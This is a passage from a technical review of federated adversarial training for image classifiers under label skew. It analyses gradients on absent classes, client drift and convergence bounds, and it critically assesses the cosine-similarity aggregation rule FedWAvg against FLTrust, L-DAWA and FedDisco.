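The gradient of the loss shows what happens to a missing class during training. Let $z_c$ be the model's logit for class $c$ and $p_c$ the probability it gives that class. For an image with label $y$, the cross-entropy loss and its derivative are

$$\mathcal{L} = -z_y + \log\sum_l e^{z_l}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_c} = \begin{cases} p_c - 1 & \text{if } c = y \\ p_c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

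If the client has no images of class $a$, the label $y$ is never $a$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that class's logit is always $p_a$. Since $p_a$ is always positive, every local gradient descent step pushes the logit down.

Averaged over the client's data, the derivative of the loss with respect to a class's logit is the class's mean predicted probability minus its share of the data. For a class that the client holds, the derivative reaches zero when the two match. An absent class has a share of zero, so its derivative reaches zero only if its predicted probability is zero, as Bayes' rule requires. No finite logit gives a probability of exactly zero, so training never quite stops pushing the logit down.

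When a client trains on a picture of a cat, it correctly lowers the "dog" score for that picture, but the same update also lowers the score for pictures of dogs. The classification head computes the score as $z_a = w_a \cdot h + b_a$, where $h$ is the vector of features that the earlier layers extract. The derivative of the loss is $p_a$ for the bias $b_a$ and $p_a h$ for the weights $w_a$. A gradient step therefore lowers the bias, which makes "dog" less likely for every image, and moves the weights away from the cat's features, which makes "dog" less likely for images that share those features, such as dogs. Training on dog images would counteract both changes, but this client has no dog images.

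An attack can make the push much stronger. The next table shows this with values calculated from invented probabilities, not measured in an experiment. The client holds only cats and ships, and the image is a cat.

| Class | On this client? | Derivative, clean image | Derivative, attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (true label) | yes | 0.90 − 1 = −0.10 | 0.30 − 1 = −0.70 |
| Ship | yes | 0.01 | 0.02 |
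| Dog | no | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Seven other classes together | no | 0.04 | 0.18 |

The attack makes the push against "dog" ten times as strong and raises the total push against absent classes from 0.09 to 0.68. A successful attack always increases the total push against the wrong classes, because the derivatives for those classes add up to $1 - p_y$ and the attack lowers $p_y$. How much of that increase falls on absent classes depends on which classes the attack steers the image toward, but with two classes per client, eight of the nine wrong classes are absent.

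This doesn't prove that FAT ends up with worse models. The push fades as the absent class's probability approaches zero, and after that the attack has to steer cats towards ships instead. Ordinary training approaches the same end point more slowly. But the attack may keep the push going for longer. *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model needs more epochs to reach near-zero error on adversarial examples than on clean ones. A client that gives the right class 99.9% probability on its clean images has almost no gradient left, while one that gives it 60% on its attacked images still has a large one.

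Clients unlearn classes very quickly. Chen and colleagues started five clients from the same well-trained CIFAR-10 model and trained each adversarially for one pass over its own data, under a Dirichlet partition with β = 0.1. They used FedGAIRAT, which weights each image by how easy it is to attack. Afterwards, clean accuracy was exactly 0% for 29 of the 50 client-class pairs. Client 1 recognized 97% of the images in class 8 and none in six other classes. (Some per-class robust accuracies in the same experiment are up to 20 points higher than the clean ones, which a working attack shouldn't produce, so the clean figures are safer to use.) Chen and colleagues don't report the same test with ordinary training, so the experiment doesn't show whether clients would unlearn classes more slowly without the attack.

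Averaging can undo some of this damage. If each client takes one full gradient step per round, federated training matches central training, so updates to the "dog" output from clients with and without dog examples combine exactly as they would on pooled data. This also holds for adversarial training, because every client attacks the same global model at the first step. The damage therefore depends on clients taking many steps between averages.

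Reducing the number of local passes helped very little in the one direct test. Zhu and colleagues trained five clients on skewed CIFAR-10, and cutting local training from ten passes per round to one raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 32.58% to 33.18%. But with 10,000 images per client and batches of 32, one pass is still about 313 steps, which may be more than enough for a client's model to unlearn a class.

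### Each client attacks its own biased model

The most popular explanation for the extra damage under FAT is a feedback loop. A client's model drifts towards the classes it holds. PGD then uses that model's gradients to make the next adversarial examples, so they reflect the model's bias, and training on them makes the model more biased. The client trains on $x + \delta^*(\theta_k)$, where the worst-case perturbation $\delta^*$ depends on the client's own parameters $\theta_k$. In ordinary training, the images don't depend on the model.

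Under label skew alone, images of a given class, such as cats, follow the same distribution on every client. In federated adversarial training (FAT), each client alters its images to attack its own local model. Once the local models differ, clients alter their cat images differently, so FAT can add feature skew to the label skew.

Zhu and colleagues call the loop a conjecture and support it mainly with measurements of client drift, which is the mean distance over clients, $\|\theta_k - \theta_s\|_2$, between a client's parameters and the averaged model's. Drift grew as the training attack got stronger, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, where they raised the budget from 1/255 to 4/255. They also trained small networks on synthetic two-dimensional data split between two clients, and adversarial training bent a client's decision boundary further towards its own data than ordinary training did.

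They also found that robust accuracy fell late in training. With five clients on skewed CIFAR-10, it rose at first and then dropped sharply, while a centrally trained model showed no comparable decline. The drop was larger when the clients trained against stronger attacks:

| Dataset | Training budget | Drop from best to last round, in points |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 6.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 11.16 |
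| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 13.06 |
| SVHN | 1/255 | 4.65 |
| SVHN | 2/255 | 5.63 |
| SVHN | 4/255 | 6.43 |

Zhu and colleagues tested all models on a given dataset with the same attack, so the differences come from training. Part of the trend may occur because a model trained against a stronger attack usually reaches a higher peak and can drop further from it. A model adversarially trained on a single machine can also lose robustness late in training, when it keeps improving on its training examples but gets worse on new ones. This robust overfitting should be worse when each client has only a fifth of the data, even if no classes are missing.

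The drift measurements have a similar problem. A stronger attack raises the loss and usually the gradients, so models move further in every round, whether or not they move in conflicting directions. Measuring drift at the same attack strengths on an IID partition would separate these two effects, but Zhu and colleagues don't report that comparison. They find that their remedy, which gives more weight to clients with low adversarial loss, helps about as much on IID CIFAR-10 as on skewed CIFAR-10. They suggest this is because adversarial training makes large networks overfit in different directions even on similar data, in which case the feedback loop can occur without missing classes.

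Reducing drift doesn't necessarily improve robustness. FedProx reduces drift directly by adding a penalty to each client's loss for moving away from the global model. Zhu and colleagues compared it with FedAvg on a skewed CIFAR-10 split with five clients and unequal amounts of data. Drift in round 100 was 42% lower with FedProx (16.47, against 28.53 with FedAvg), but robust accuracy was only 0.4 points higher (31.90%, against 31.50%). Zhu and colleagues say they are concerned with the rise in drift during training rather than its level, but drift rose in both runs, and with FedProx it tripled, from 5.36 in round 10 to 16.47 in round 100.

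Zhang and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training on imbalanced local data biases the decision boundary more than ordinary training on the same data does. They expect the gap between common and rare classes to widen because adversarial images are as imbalanced as the clean images they are made from, and are harder to fit. Their evidence comes from one randomly chosen client. Its clean accuracy under ordinary training declines from its common classes to its rare ones, and its robust accuracy declines in a similar way. This confirms the bias in both cases but doesn't show that the attack increases it.

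A simpler mechanism may matter as much as the feedback loop. To resist an attack that makes a cat look like a dog, a model trained on both animals has to find features that still separate them under attack. A client with no dog images can resist the same attack by never predicting "dog". This raises its robust accuracy on its own data, but it learns nothing that would help the global model, which has to recognize dogs. This mechanism follows from the gradient calculation, but none of these papers tests it directly.

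Clients may not learn to separate two classes under attack if none of them holds both. Ten classes make 45 pairs, and with IID data every client can learn to separate all of them. In the 4-class arrangement shown earlier, at least one client holds both classes in 25 of the pairs. In a 2-class partition where no two clients share a class, this falls to 5 pairs. Ordinary training on that partition is missing the same 40 pairs, but a pretrained network already has features that separate most unaltered images of cats and dogs. Its resistance to attack has to come almost entirely from the clients' training.

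### Where in the network the client models differ

A single distance between a client model and the global model doesn't show which layers have drifted. Aldahdooh and colleagues compared the models layer by layer using SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis), which feeds the same images to two networks and measures how well linear combinations of a layer's outputs in one network match those in the other. Unlike a plain distance between parameters, SVCCA is unaffected by differences such as the order of the neurons.

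At layer 1, the similarity between clients and server converged under every aggregation rule tested. At layer 9, the similarity depended on the rule, and the drift remained visible. So the clients' models differ mainly in the later stages of processing an image.

This is what the gradient calculation would lead us to expect. Early layers mostly respond to edges, colours and textures, which occur in all classes, so a client with cats and ships can learn much the same edge detectors as one with dogs and trucks. Later layers combine these into features that distinguish one class from another. The conflict over missing classes enters at the head, where each client pushes a different set of logits down. It then reaches the features $h$ through the derivative

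$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} = \sum_c \big(p_c - \mathbb{1}[c = y]\big)\,w_c$$

which contains every class's head weights, including those of absent classes. (The symbol $\mathbb{1}[c = y]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise.) Layers close to the head feel this most directly.

Aldahdooh and colleagues go further and place the drift in the classification head itself. Similarity measurements at two layers can't establish that, because layer 9 comes before the head and they don't report similarity for the layers in between. They also rely on Chen and colleagues, whose theory concerns the model's output probabilities and doesn't identify which layer is responsible.

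Comparing the heads gives more direct evidence. The aggregation rule computes each client's weight from the cosine similarity between that client's head and the global head. With five clients on IID data, the weights stay close to 0.2. Under federated adversarial training on skewed data, they are far from 0.2 in the early rounds, and further when the skew is stronger. Ordinary training on skewed data gives weights close to 0.2 for some transformers but not for others.

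That seems to link adversarial training to larger drift in the head, but FAT also used the higher learning rate, so its heads would probably move further even if the attack had no effect. The weights also show only how much the clients differ from each other. If all five heads had moved away from the global head by the same angle, each would get a weight of 0.2, however large that angle was.

### What the convergence proofs cover

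Li, Song and Yang (2023) prove in *Federated Adversarial Learning* that FAT can converge even when clients take several local steps and hold different data. With a suitable learning rate and enough rounds, the training loss can become as small as one likes. Their proof is for over-parameterised networks, which have so many neurons that they can fit the training data while their parameters barely move. Aldahdooh and colleagues add that analyses of FAT normally assume a smooth robust loss, whose gradient changes gradually as the parameters change. PGD doesn't guarantee this, because a small change in the model can switch the worst attack from one direction to another.

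A small training loss doesn't guarantee robustness on new images, so the theorem is compatible with poor robust accuracy in the experiments. The theorem also doesn't compare FAT with ordinary training, so it can't explain why missing classes would hurt FAT more.

A bound from Zhu and colleagues shows more clearly how differences between clients enter. They adapt an earlier result for FedAvg and find that after $T$ rounds the excess loss is at most a quantity that shrinks roughly as $1/T$. With the usual FedAvg weights, its size grows with

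$$B = \sum_{k}\Big(\frac{n_k}{n}\Big)^2\delta_k^2 + 6S\,\Gamma + 8(E-1)^2G^2, \qquad \Gamma = \mathcal{L}^* - \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\mathcal{L}_k^*$$

Here $\delta_k^2$ is the noise in client $k$'s gradients, $S$ measures how quickly gradients can change, $E$ is the number of local steps, and $G^2$ is an upper bound on the average squared size of a gradient. $\Gamma$ measures heterogeneity by comparing $\mathcal{L}^*$, the lowest loss that one shared model can reach on everyone's data, with $\mathcal{L}_k^*$, the lowest loss client $k$ could reach with its own model.

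Missing classes may also do more harm under attack because $\Gamma$ is larger, though Zhu and colleagues don't report its value for either kind of training. A large network can fit unaltered images of all ten classes almost perfectly, so $\mathcal{L}^*$ and every $\mathcal{L}_k^*$ are near zero, and so is $\Gamma$. Under attack, two classes are much easier to separate than ten. To take invented numbers, if the lowest possible loss were 1.4 for the shared model and 0.4 for each client alone, $\Gamma$ would be 1.0. An attack that enlarges gradients would also raise $G^2$, and the $G^2$ term grows with the square of the number of local steps.

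The bound assumes that the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), but a deep network's loss isn't. The bound also shrinks towards zero as rounds accumulate, whatever the value of $B$, so it predicts slower learning on skewed data but the same final loss. It can't explain why robust accuracy rises and then falls by 13 points.

### Does skew lower robust accuracy more than clean accuracy?

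If local attacks were the main cause of the damage, we would expect skew to reduce a FAT model's robust accuracy by a larger share than its clean accuracy. Four groups report both accuracies on IID data and on skewed data. We calculated the shares in this table from their results.

| FAT experiment | Clean accuracy, IID → skewed | Share lost | Robust accuracy, IID → skewed | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
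| Chen and colleagues, PGD training | 75.89% → 46.96% | 38% | 42.16% → 26.74% | 37% |
| Chen and colleagues, MixFAT | 79.62% → 53.35% | 33% | 37.57% → 26.27% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues, TRADES | 74.29% → 46.06% | 38% | 44.35% → 26.31% | 41% |
| Zhang and colleagues, PGD training | 57.99% → 46.84% | 19% | 31.95% → 26.79% | 16% |
| Zhang and colleagues, TRADES | 64.94% → 60.94% | 6% | 32.93% → 27.06% | 18% |
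| Zhu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 69.35% → 57.45% | 17% | 37.43% → 32.58% | 13% |
| Zhu and colleagues, SVHN | 93.52% → 91.24% | 2% | 72.24% → 68.87% | 5% |
| Aldahdooh and colleagues, 4-class | 89.7% → 85.7% | 4% | 27.5% → 22.8% | 17% |
| Aldahdooh and colleagues, 2-class | 89.7% → 71.2% | 21% | 27.5% → 8.0% | 71% |

All rows use FedAvg. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of an image. Chen and colleagues used CIFAR-10 with five clients, a Dirichlet partition with β = 0.1, and a 20-step PGD test attack at 8/255. Zhu and colleagues also used 20-step PGD (at 4/255 for SVHN) and five clients, each with some images of every class. Zhang and colleagues averaged robust accuracy over four attacks. The last two rows are means over the twelve transformers under PGD-7.

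The convolutional networks mostly lose similar shares of clean and robust accuracy. With plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both found a slightly larger loss in the clean share. Of the five adversarial training methods that Zhang and colleagues tried with FedAvg, only TRADES and AVMixup lost a larger share of robust accuracy than of clean accuracy. These results fit the class-frequency argument, which predicts damage to both kinds of accuracy, better than the explanation that the attack causes most of the harm.

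The attack may still add harm, because it could lower clean accuracy too. Testing this requires a comparison with ordinary training on the same partitions, and only the transformer experiments and those of Shah and colleagues report figures for one. In Shah and colleagues' experiments with VGG-9, skew removed about 4% of clean accuracy under ordinary training, compared with 9% of clean and 18% of robust accuracy under FAT. With NIN, the corresponding losses were about 10%, 10% and 14%. The attack does seem to add some harm in these experiments, but not much with NIN.

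The transformers' 71% loss is far larger than any in the convolutional experiments. It probably arises partly because each client has no images of eight classes, although many clients in a Dirichlet partition with β = 0.1 also have few or no images of several classes. Pretraining probably contributes too. The transformers started with ImageNet features that already worked well on clean images, so their clean accuracy could survive poor federated training even if their robustness did not. Training the same transformers from random weights on the same partitions would test this. Training on a mixture of clean and attacked images doesn't explain the loss, because MixFAT also trains on a mixture and lost similar shares of clean and robust accuracy.

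## How are client updates weighted by cosine similarity?

FedWAvg is a variant of FedAvg that gives more weight to clients whose classification heads still point in nearly the same direction as the global head. Aldahdooh and colleagues proposed it in the first version of their paper in 2022 and analysed it mathematically in their 2026 revision. Only the server's averaging step differs from FedAvg. Missing classes distort the head first, so comparing heads is a reasonable way to find clients that have drifted.

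### One aggregation step

At the end of a round, the server has the global model it sent out and the models the clients sent back. It takes the last-layer parameters of each, which form a vector $g$ for the global model and $l_k$ for client $k$. It then computes

$$c_k = \frac{g\cdot l_k}{\|g\|\,\|l_k\|}, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{q c_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{q c_j}}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\theta_{t+1}^{k}$$

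The first formula is the cosine of the angle between the two heads. It equals 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The second is a softmax, which turns the cosines into positive weights that add up to one. The scale factor $q$ controls how strongly a difference in cosine affects the weights. In the third step, the server uses these weights to average the clients' whole models, including the layers it didn't compare.

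For ViT-S with the CLS head, the last layer has 384 × 10 weights and 10 biases, or 3,850 parameters. These make up less than 0.02% of the model's 22 million parameters, and they determine how heavily the rest of a client's model is weighted.

FedWAvg adds no communication, because the clients already send their heads to the server. Comparing five heads takes tens of thousands of arithmetic operations per round, which is negligible next to the training. However, the server has to see each client's head separately, so FedWAvg wouldn't work unchanged with secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that reveals only the sum of the clients' updates.

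The FedWAvg formula doesn't include $n_k$, the amount of data a client has. In the invented Dirichlet split shown earlier, FedAvg would give a client with 13,500 images more than twice the weight of a client with 6,000, while FedWAvg would give them the same weight if their cosines were equal.

### Five clients with different cosines

The cosines in this table are invented, and the weights follow from the formula.

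| Client | Cosine | Angle to global head | Weight, q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 8° | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.263 | 0.657 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 11° | 0.200 | 0.204 | 0.238 | 0.242 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 14° | 0.200 | 0.202 | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 18° | 0.200 | 0.198 | 0.176 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 26° | 0.200 | 0.189 | 0.107 | 0.0001 |

The ratio of two clients' weights is $e^{q(c_a - c_b)}$, so it depends only on $q$ and the gap between their cosines. The cosines of clients 1 and 5 differ by 0.09. At $q = 1$, client 1 gets 1.09 times the weight of client 5, which is hardly different from FedAvg, and at $q = 10$ it gets 2.46 times the weight. For one client to get 1.5 times the weight of another, their cosines must differ by about 0.41 at $q = 1$ but only about 0.04 at $q = 10$. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested both values of $q$.

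At $q = 0$, every client gets the weight $1/K$, and FedWAvg is the same as FedAvg if the clients have equal amounts of data. As $q$ goes to infinity, the client with the highest cosine gets all the weight (clients that tie share it). Under a 2-class partition, the new global model would then be the model of a client that had just trained for a round on two classes.

Even a moderate $q$ underweights some classes when no two clients share a class. If only client 5 has images of horses and trucks, its weight of 0.107 at $q = 10$ means that the only update trained on those classes in that round counts about half as much as it would under FedAvg.

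### Comparing heads is different from comparing updates

Although FedWAvg sounds like a rule that favours clients whose updates agree, it doesn't compare updates at all. It compares the parameters after training with the parameters before training. Write client $k$'s head as $l_k = g + \Delta_k$, where $\Delta_k$ is the client's update. When the update is small compared with the head,

$$1 - c_k \approx \frac{\|\Delta_k^{\perp}\|^2}{2\,\|g\|^2}$$

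where $\Delta_k^{\perp}$ is the part of the update at right angles to $g$. The cosine therefore shows how far the client has turned the head, but not which way.

In a two-parameter example, the global head is (10, 0), client A's training moves it to (10, 1), and client B's moves it to (10, −1). These updates are exact opposites, but both clients' heads have a cosine of 0.995 with the global head, so FedWAvg gives them equal weights and their updates cancel in the average. Client C barely changes the head, ending at (10, 0.1), and gets the highest weight of the three because its cosine is almost exactly 1.

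The cosine can't distinguish between possible reasons why client C's head moved so little. The global model may already suit the client's data, in which case a higher weight is sensible. But the client's gradients may have been small for some other reason, and then the server gives the most weight to the client that contributed least.

The formula is not specific to adversarial training. The attack affects the weights only by changing the clients' heads, and Aldahdooh and colleagues also use FedWAvg with ordinary training.

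### Why the weighted drift can't rise with q

The main theorem about FedWAvg starts from an identity. Divide each head by its length, so that $\hat g$ and $\hat l_k$ have length one. The squared distance between them is

$$d_k = \|\hat g - \hat l_k\|^2 = 1 + 1 - 2\,\hat g\cdot\hat l_k = 2(1 - c_k)$$

A higher cosine is the same thing as a smaller distance. Since $c_k = 1 - d_k/2$, the weights can also be written as

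$$w_k = \frac{e^{-q d_k/2}}{\sum_j e^{-q d_j/2}}$$

so a client's weight falls exponentially with the squared distance between its normalised head and the global one. Aldahdooh and colleagues call this distance the directional drift of the head. Let $\bar d(q) = \sum_k w_k d_k$ be the weighted average drift. Differentiating the softmax gives $dw_k/dq = w_k(c_k - \bar c)$, where $\bar c$ is the weighted average cosine, and therefore

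$$\frac{d\bar d}{dq} = \sum_k w_k\,(c_k - \bar c)\,d_k = -\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_w(d)$$

A variance can't be negative, so raising $q$ never raises the weighted drift. At $q = 0$ the drift is the plain average over clients, which is what FedAvg gives when clients have equal data. So the weighted drift under FedWAvg is never higher than under FedAvg for the same client heads.

In the example, the five squared distances are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.20, and their plain average is 0.084. The weighted average is 0.082 at $q = 1$, 0.067 at $q = 10$ and 0.029 at $q = 100$. If all clients have drifted equally far, the variance is zero and raising $q$ does not change the weighted average.

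The theorem is correct, but it means only that moving weight from large numbers to small ones lowers their weighted average. Reweighting doesn't change the client heads, and the result applies to a single round. Once two runs have used different weights, their global models differ, and the theorem can no longer be used to compare them. Aldahdooh and colleagues measured drift over training with SVCCA and found it similar for FedWAvg and FedAvg.

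The result can also fail if clients have different amounts of data. Suppose one client has 90% of the data and a cosine of 0.99, and the other has 10% and a cosine of 0.90. FedAvg weights them 0.9 and 0.1, for a weighted drift of 0.038. FedWAvg at q = 10 weights them 0.71 and 0.29, for a weighted drift of 0.072. This doesn't affect Aldahdooh and colleagues' experiments, where all five clients have equal amounts of data, but it would matter under a typical Dirichlet partition.

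### How small can a client's weight get?

Aldahdooh and colleagues prove that every client keeps a weight of at least $e^{-2q}/K$. Every cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the numerator of the softmax is at least $e^{-q}$ and the denominator is at most $K e^{q}$. Dividing these gives the bound.

With five clients, the minimum is 0.027 at q = 1, a little over an eighth of an equal share. At q = 10 it is about 0.0000000004, so the guarantee that FedWAvg never excludes a client means almost nothing at that setting. (It isn't a defence against malicious clients either, as Aldahdooh and colleagues point out.)

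The bound describes the worst case, in which a client has completely reversed the head. The actual gap $\Delta_c$ between the highest and lowest cosines gives a tighter minimum of $e^{-q\Delta_c}/K$. In the example the gap is 0.09, so no client can have a weight below 0.081 at q = 10, and client 5's actual weight is 0.107. Whether q = 10 nearly excludes a client therefore depends on how far apart the cosines are in practice. With a gap of 0.5, a client's weight could fall to about 0.0013.

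Very uneven weights make the average less reliable statistically, because it depends on fewer clients' data. Aldahdooh and colleagues measure the unevenness by $K\sum_k w_k^2$, which is 1 for equal weights and $K$ when one client has all the weight. They bound it by $e^{4q}$ and conclude that a larger $q$ should help mainly under strong skew, where there is more drift to remove.

The conclusion is plausible, but the bound gives little support for it. With five clients the unevenness can't exceed 5, and the bound, $e^{4q}$, passes 5 at q = 0.4. At q = 10 the bound is about 2 × 10¹⁷, while the real value in the example is 1.07. A second theorem, which bounds the adversarial loss on new data, has the same problem because it multiplies the ordinary sampling error by $e^{2q}$, or about 485 million at q = 10. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe it as a prediction that q = 10 works best under strong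 skew and say their results agree, but those results were already in the 2022 version, so they aren't an independent test.

### What the theory leaves open

There is no proof that training with FedWAvg converges. Proofs for FedAvg usually show that each round reduces a fixed loss by some amount, then add up the reductions. FedWAvg's weights change every round, so the weighted loss changes too, and an update that reduces one round's loss could increase the next round's. A proof would have to show that the total change in the weights during training is bounded, and Aldahdooh and colleagues don't derive such a bound.

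Treating the weights as a function of the model's parameters doesn't solve the problem. If $F_k$ is client $k$'s adversarial loss, the gradient of the weighted loss is

$$\nabla \sum_k w_k F_k = \sum_k w_k \nabla F_k + \sum_k F_k \nabla w_k$$

The server's averaging corresponds only to the first sum. The second sum describes how the weights change with the parameters, and FedWAvg omits it. So FedWAvg doesn't follow the gradient of its own weighted loss, and a proof would need to show that the omitted sum is small.

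The attack also adds a difficulty, because even if PGD gets close to the worst loss, the resulting gradient may not be close to the right one. The existing convergence proof by Li, Song and Yang doesn't apply here, because it covers only equal weights and a two-layer network.

Nobody has shown that lower head drift leads to higher robust accuracy, which Aldahdooh and colleagues describe as the main open theoretical question. There are good reasons to doubt a simple link. Letting $q$ go to infinity minimises the weighted drift but gives one client all the weight in the global model. Setting the learning rate to zero removes drift, but the model learns nothing. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, FedProx also reduced client drift but hardly improved robust accuracy. Some drift is a normal part of learning, and cosine similarity can't distinguish it from harmful drift.

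### The weights even out after about ten rounds

In FAT, label skew initially moves the weights away from the near-equal values of the IID case, but Aldahdooh and colleagues report that the weights approach 0.2 after about ten rounds in every partition.

The weights may become almost equal because every client's update has become small compared with the head, rather than because the clients have come to agree. The learning rate in FAT starts at 0.1 and falls by 5% per round, so after ten rounds it is about 0.06. Drift grows with the square of the update's size, so the lower learning rate alone would reduce drift by nearly two thirds if nothing else changed. The head is probably also trained from scratch, since the pretrained networks had 1,000 ImageNet classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. A new head's parameters tend to be small, so updates change their direction easily at first and less easily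 as they grow. The clients' updates to the head could therefore still conflict in round 40, even though their weights are almost equal.

FedWAvg does nearly the same thing as FedAvg for about 40 of the 50 rounds. Aldahdooh and colleagues show that the total difference between the two sets of weights is at most $q\Delta_c$, where $\Delta_c$ measures how far apart the cosines are, so the difference vanishes as the cosines converge. At q = 10, the cosines must be about ten times closer together than at q = 1 to give the same bound, so FedWAvg may differ from FedAvg for longer at q = 10.

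If FedWAvg improves the final model's robustness, most of the improvement must come from the early rounds, unless it is due to chance. Early updates in a better direction could affect the final model. A simple test would be to use FedWAvg for the first ten rounds and FedAvg for the rest, then do the reverse.

### FLTrust, L-DAWA and FedDisco

Aldahdooh and colleagues cite several weighting rules as precedents for FedWAvg, including those from *FLTrust* (2020), *L-DAWA* by Rehman, Gao and colleagues (2023), and *FedDisco* by Ye, Xu and colleagues (2023). These three use an angle or a discrepancy to set the weights, but they compare different things, and none was designed for FAT.

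| Rule | What it compares | How the comparison sets the weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedWAvg | A client's head with the previous global head | Softmax of the cosine, every round | Label skew in FAT |
| FLTrust | A client's update with an update made by the server | Cosine, with negative values set to zero, every round | Malicious clients |
| L-DAWA | Each layer of a client's model with the same layer of the previous global model | The cosine itself divided by K, every round | Uneven data in self-supervised learning |
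| FedDisco | A client's class proportions with equal proportions | Dataset size minus a multiple of the discrepancy, from class proportions sent once | Label skew in ordinary training |

FLTrust needs a small, clean dataset on the server, for example 100 labelled images. In each round, the server trains its own copy of the global model on those images, which gives a reference update $\Delta_0$. It then combines the clients' updates $\Delta_k$ as follows:

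$$s_k = \frac{\Delta_k\cdot\Delta_0}{\|\Delta_k\|\,\|\Delta_0\|}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_j \max(0, s_j)}\sum_k \max(0, s_k)\,\frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_k\|}\,\Delta_k$$

The server multiplies $\Delta$ by a global learning rate and adds it to the global model. A client update whose cosine similarity with the server's update is negative gets a weight of zero. The rest are rescaled to the length of the server's update so that no client can dominate by sending a very large one.

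In the earlier example with two parameters, suppose the server's own update is (0, 0.5). FLTrust gives clients A and C full trust, halving A's update and enlarging C's fivefold. It drops client B, whose update points in the opposite direction to the server's, but FedWAvg treats A and B identically.

That sensitivity to direction could be a problem under label skew. An honest client with only cats and ships may well send an update that points away from one based on all ten classes. If no other client has cats or ships, dropping that update would remove both classes from the round. *FLTrust* reports that the method works as long as the server's data doesn't differ too much from the overall training data. This condition applies to the server's images, not to each client's. To use the method for FAT, the server would presumably also have to train on attacked images, or its update would be a poor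 reference for updates from the clients' adversarial training.

L-DAWA is much closer to FedWAvg, because it also compares parameters with the previous global parameters. For layer $l$, the server computes

$$\theta_{t+1}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k^{(l)}\,\theta_{t+1}^{k,(l)}$$

where $c_k^{(l)}$ is the cosine for that layer alone. With the five cosines from the worked example, the coefficients are 0.198, 0.196, 0.194, 0.190 and 0.180. They add up to 0.958, not one, so L-DAWA shrinks the averaged layer by about 4% as well as reweighting the clients. Dividing by the sum gives relative weights of 0.207, 0.205, 0.203, 0.198 and 0.188, within 0.001 of FedWAvg's at q = 1. This is no coincidence, since $e^{c}$ is approximately $e \cdot c$ when $c$ is near 1.

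Rehman and colleagues argue that one weight per client is too crude because some layers diverge more than others. This objection would apply to FedWAvg, which uses a weight based on the head even for early layers that hardly differ between clients. But Rehman and colleagues' own comparison shows little benefit from weighting layers separately. After ten rounds with ten local passes each, the layer-wise version reached 69.34% and the version with one cosine for the whole model reached 68.90%. With five local passes, the whole-model version was slightly ahead, at 65.80% against 65.44%.

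L-DAWA was tested on self-supervised learning, in which a network learns features from unlabelled images. Accuracy was measured by freezing the trained network and training a linear classifier on its features. With ten clients holding one CIFAR-10 class each and making one local pass over their data per round, L-DAWA raised accuracy from FedAvg's 49.06% to 60.45% using the self-supervised method SimCLR, but only from 49.47% to 50.54% using another method, Barlow Twins. With 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round, plain L-DAWA was less accurate than FedAvg on CIFAR-10 with both methods.

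These are clean accuracies, and the clients trained networks that had no class scores to distort, so the experiments leave out the mechanism that FedWAvg is meant to address. It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from weighting clients differently. If the cosines are close to 1, the relative weights are almost equal, and the shrinking of the layers may matter more. Running L-DAWA with weights that add up to one would separate the two effects.

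FedDisco doesn't look at the models. Each client measures the discrepancy $d_k$ between its own class proportions and equal proportions, and sends that one number to the server in the first round. (This $d_k$ is unrelated to the head drift above.) If $n_k/n$ is the client's share of the data, its weight is

$$p_k = \frac{\max(0,\; n_k/n - a\,d_k + b)}{\sum_j \max(0,\; n_j/n - a\,d_j + b)}$$

with two constants, $a$ and $b$, that the experimenter chooses. Take two clients with equal amounts of data, one with all ten classes in equal numbers and the other with only two. Measured as a Euclidean distance, their discrepancies are 0 and 0.63. With $a$ = 0.5 and $b$ = 0.1, the balanced client gets a weight of 0.68 and the other 0.32.

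The theory is easier when the weights are fixed, and Ye and colleagues prove a bound on the optimisation error for that case. Part of this bound falls when clients with a low discrepancy get more weight. The bound assumes that a client's squared gradient exceeds the global one by at most a multiple of that client's discrepancy, and it covers ordinary rather than adversarial training. It doesn't transfer to FedWAvg, whose weights depend on the heads and change every round.

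In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, FedDisco's weights raised FedAvg's accuracy from 68.47% to 70.05% with ten clients and a Dirichlet partition (β = 0.5). The gain was larger, from 65.60% to 68.30%, when five clients had two classes each and a sixth had all ten. In that setup, the server could give more weight to the client with all ten classes.

In the 2-class partition with five equal clients, every client has the same amount of data and, if its two classes are equally common, the same discrepancy. FedDisco therefore gives each client a weight of 0.2, as long as $b$ is large enough to keep the scores above zero. The same is true of a balanced 4-class partition, so FedDisco would have been identical to FedAvg on the splits that Aldahdooh and colleagues used. FedWAvg can still give these clients different weights. Since all five are missing the same number of classes, the differences must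 come from which classes each client has, for instance if training on cats and dogs changes the direction of the head's weights more than training on ships and trucks, or from chance in the local training.

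## Does cosine-similarity weighting make the global model more robust?

FedWAvg raised average robust accuracy from 8.0% to 11.3% when each client held two of CIFAR-10's classes, but made almost no difference when each held four. The 3.4-point gain recovers about a sixth of the 19.5 points that FedAvg loses when moving from the IID partition to the 2-class one. All of this evidence comes from Aldahdooh and colleagues, who report one result per configuration.

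The researchers trained the same twelve transformers with every aggregation method, using the settings described earlier for FedAvg: five clients, 50 rounds, one local pass per round, and PGD-7 at 8/255 on half of each batch. The table gives mean robust accuracy in per cent, calculated from the individual results.

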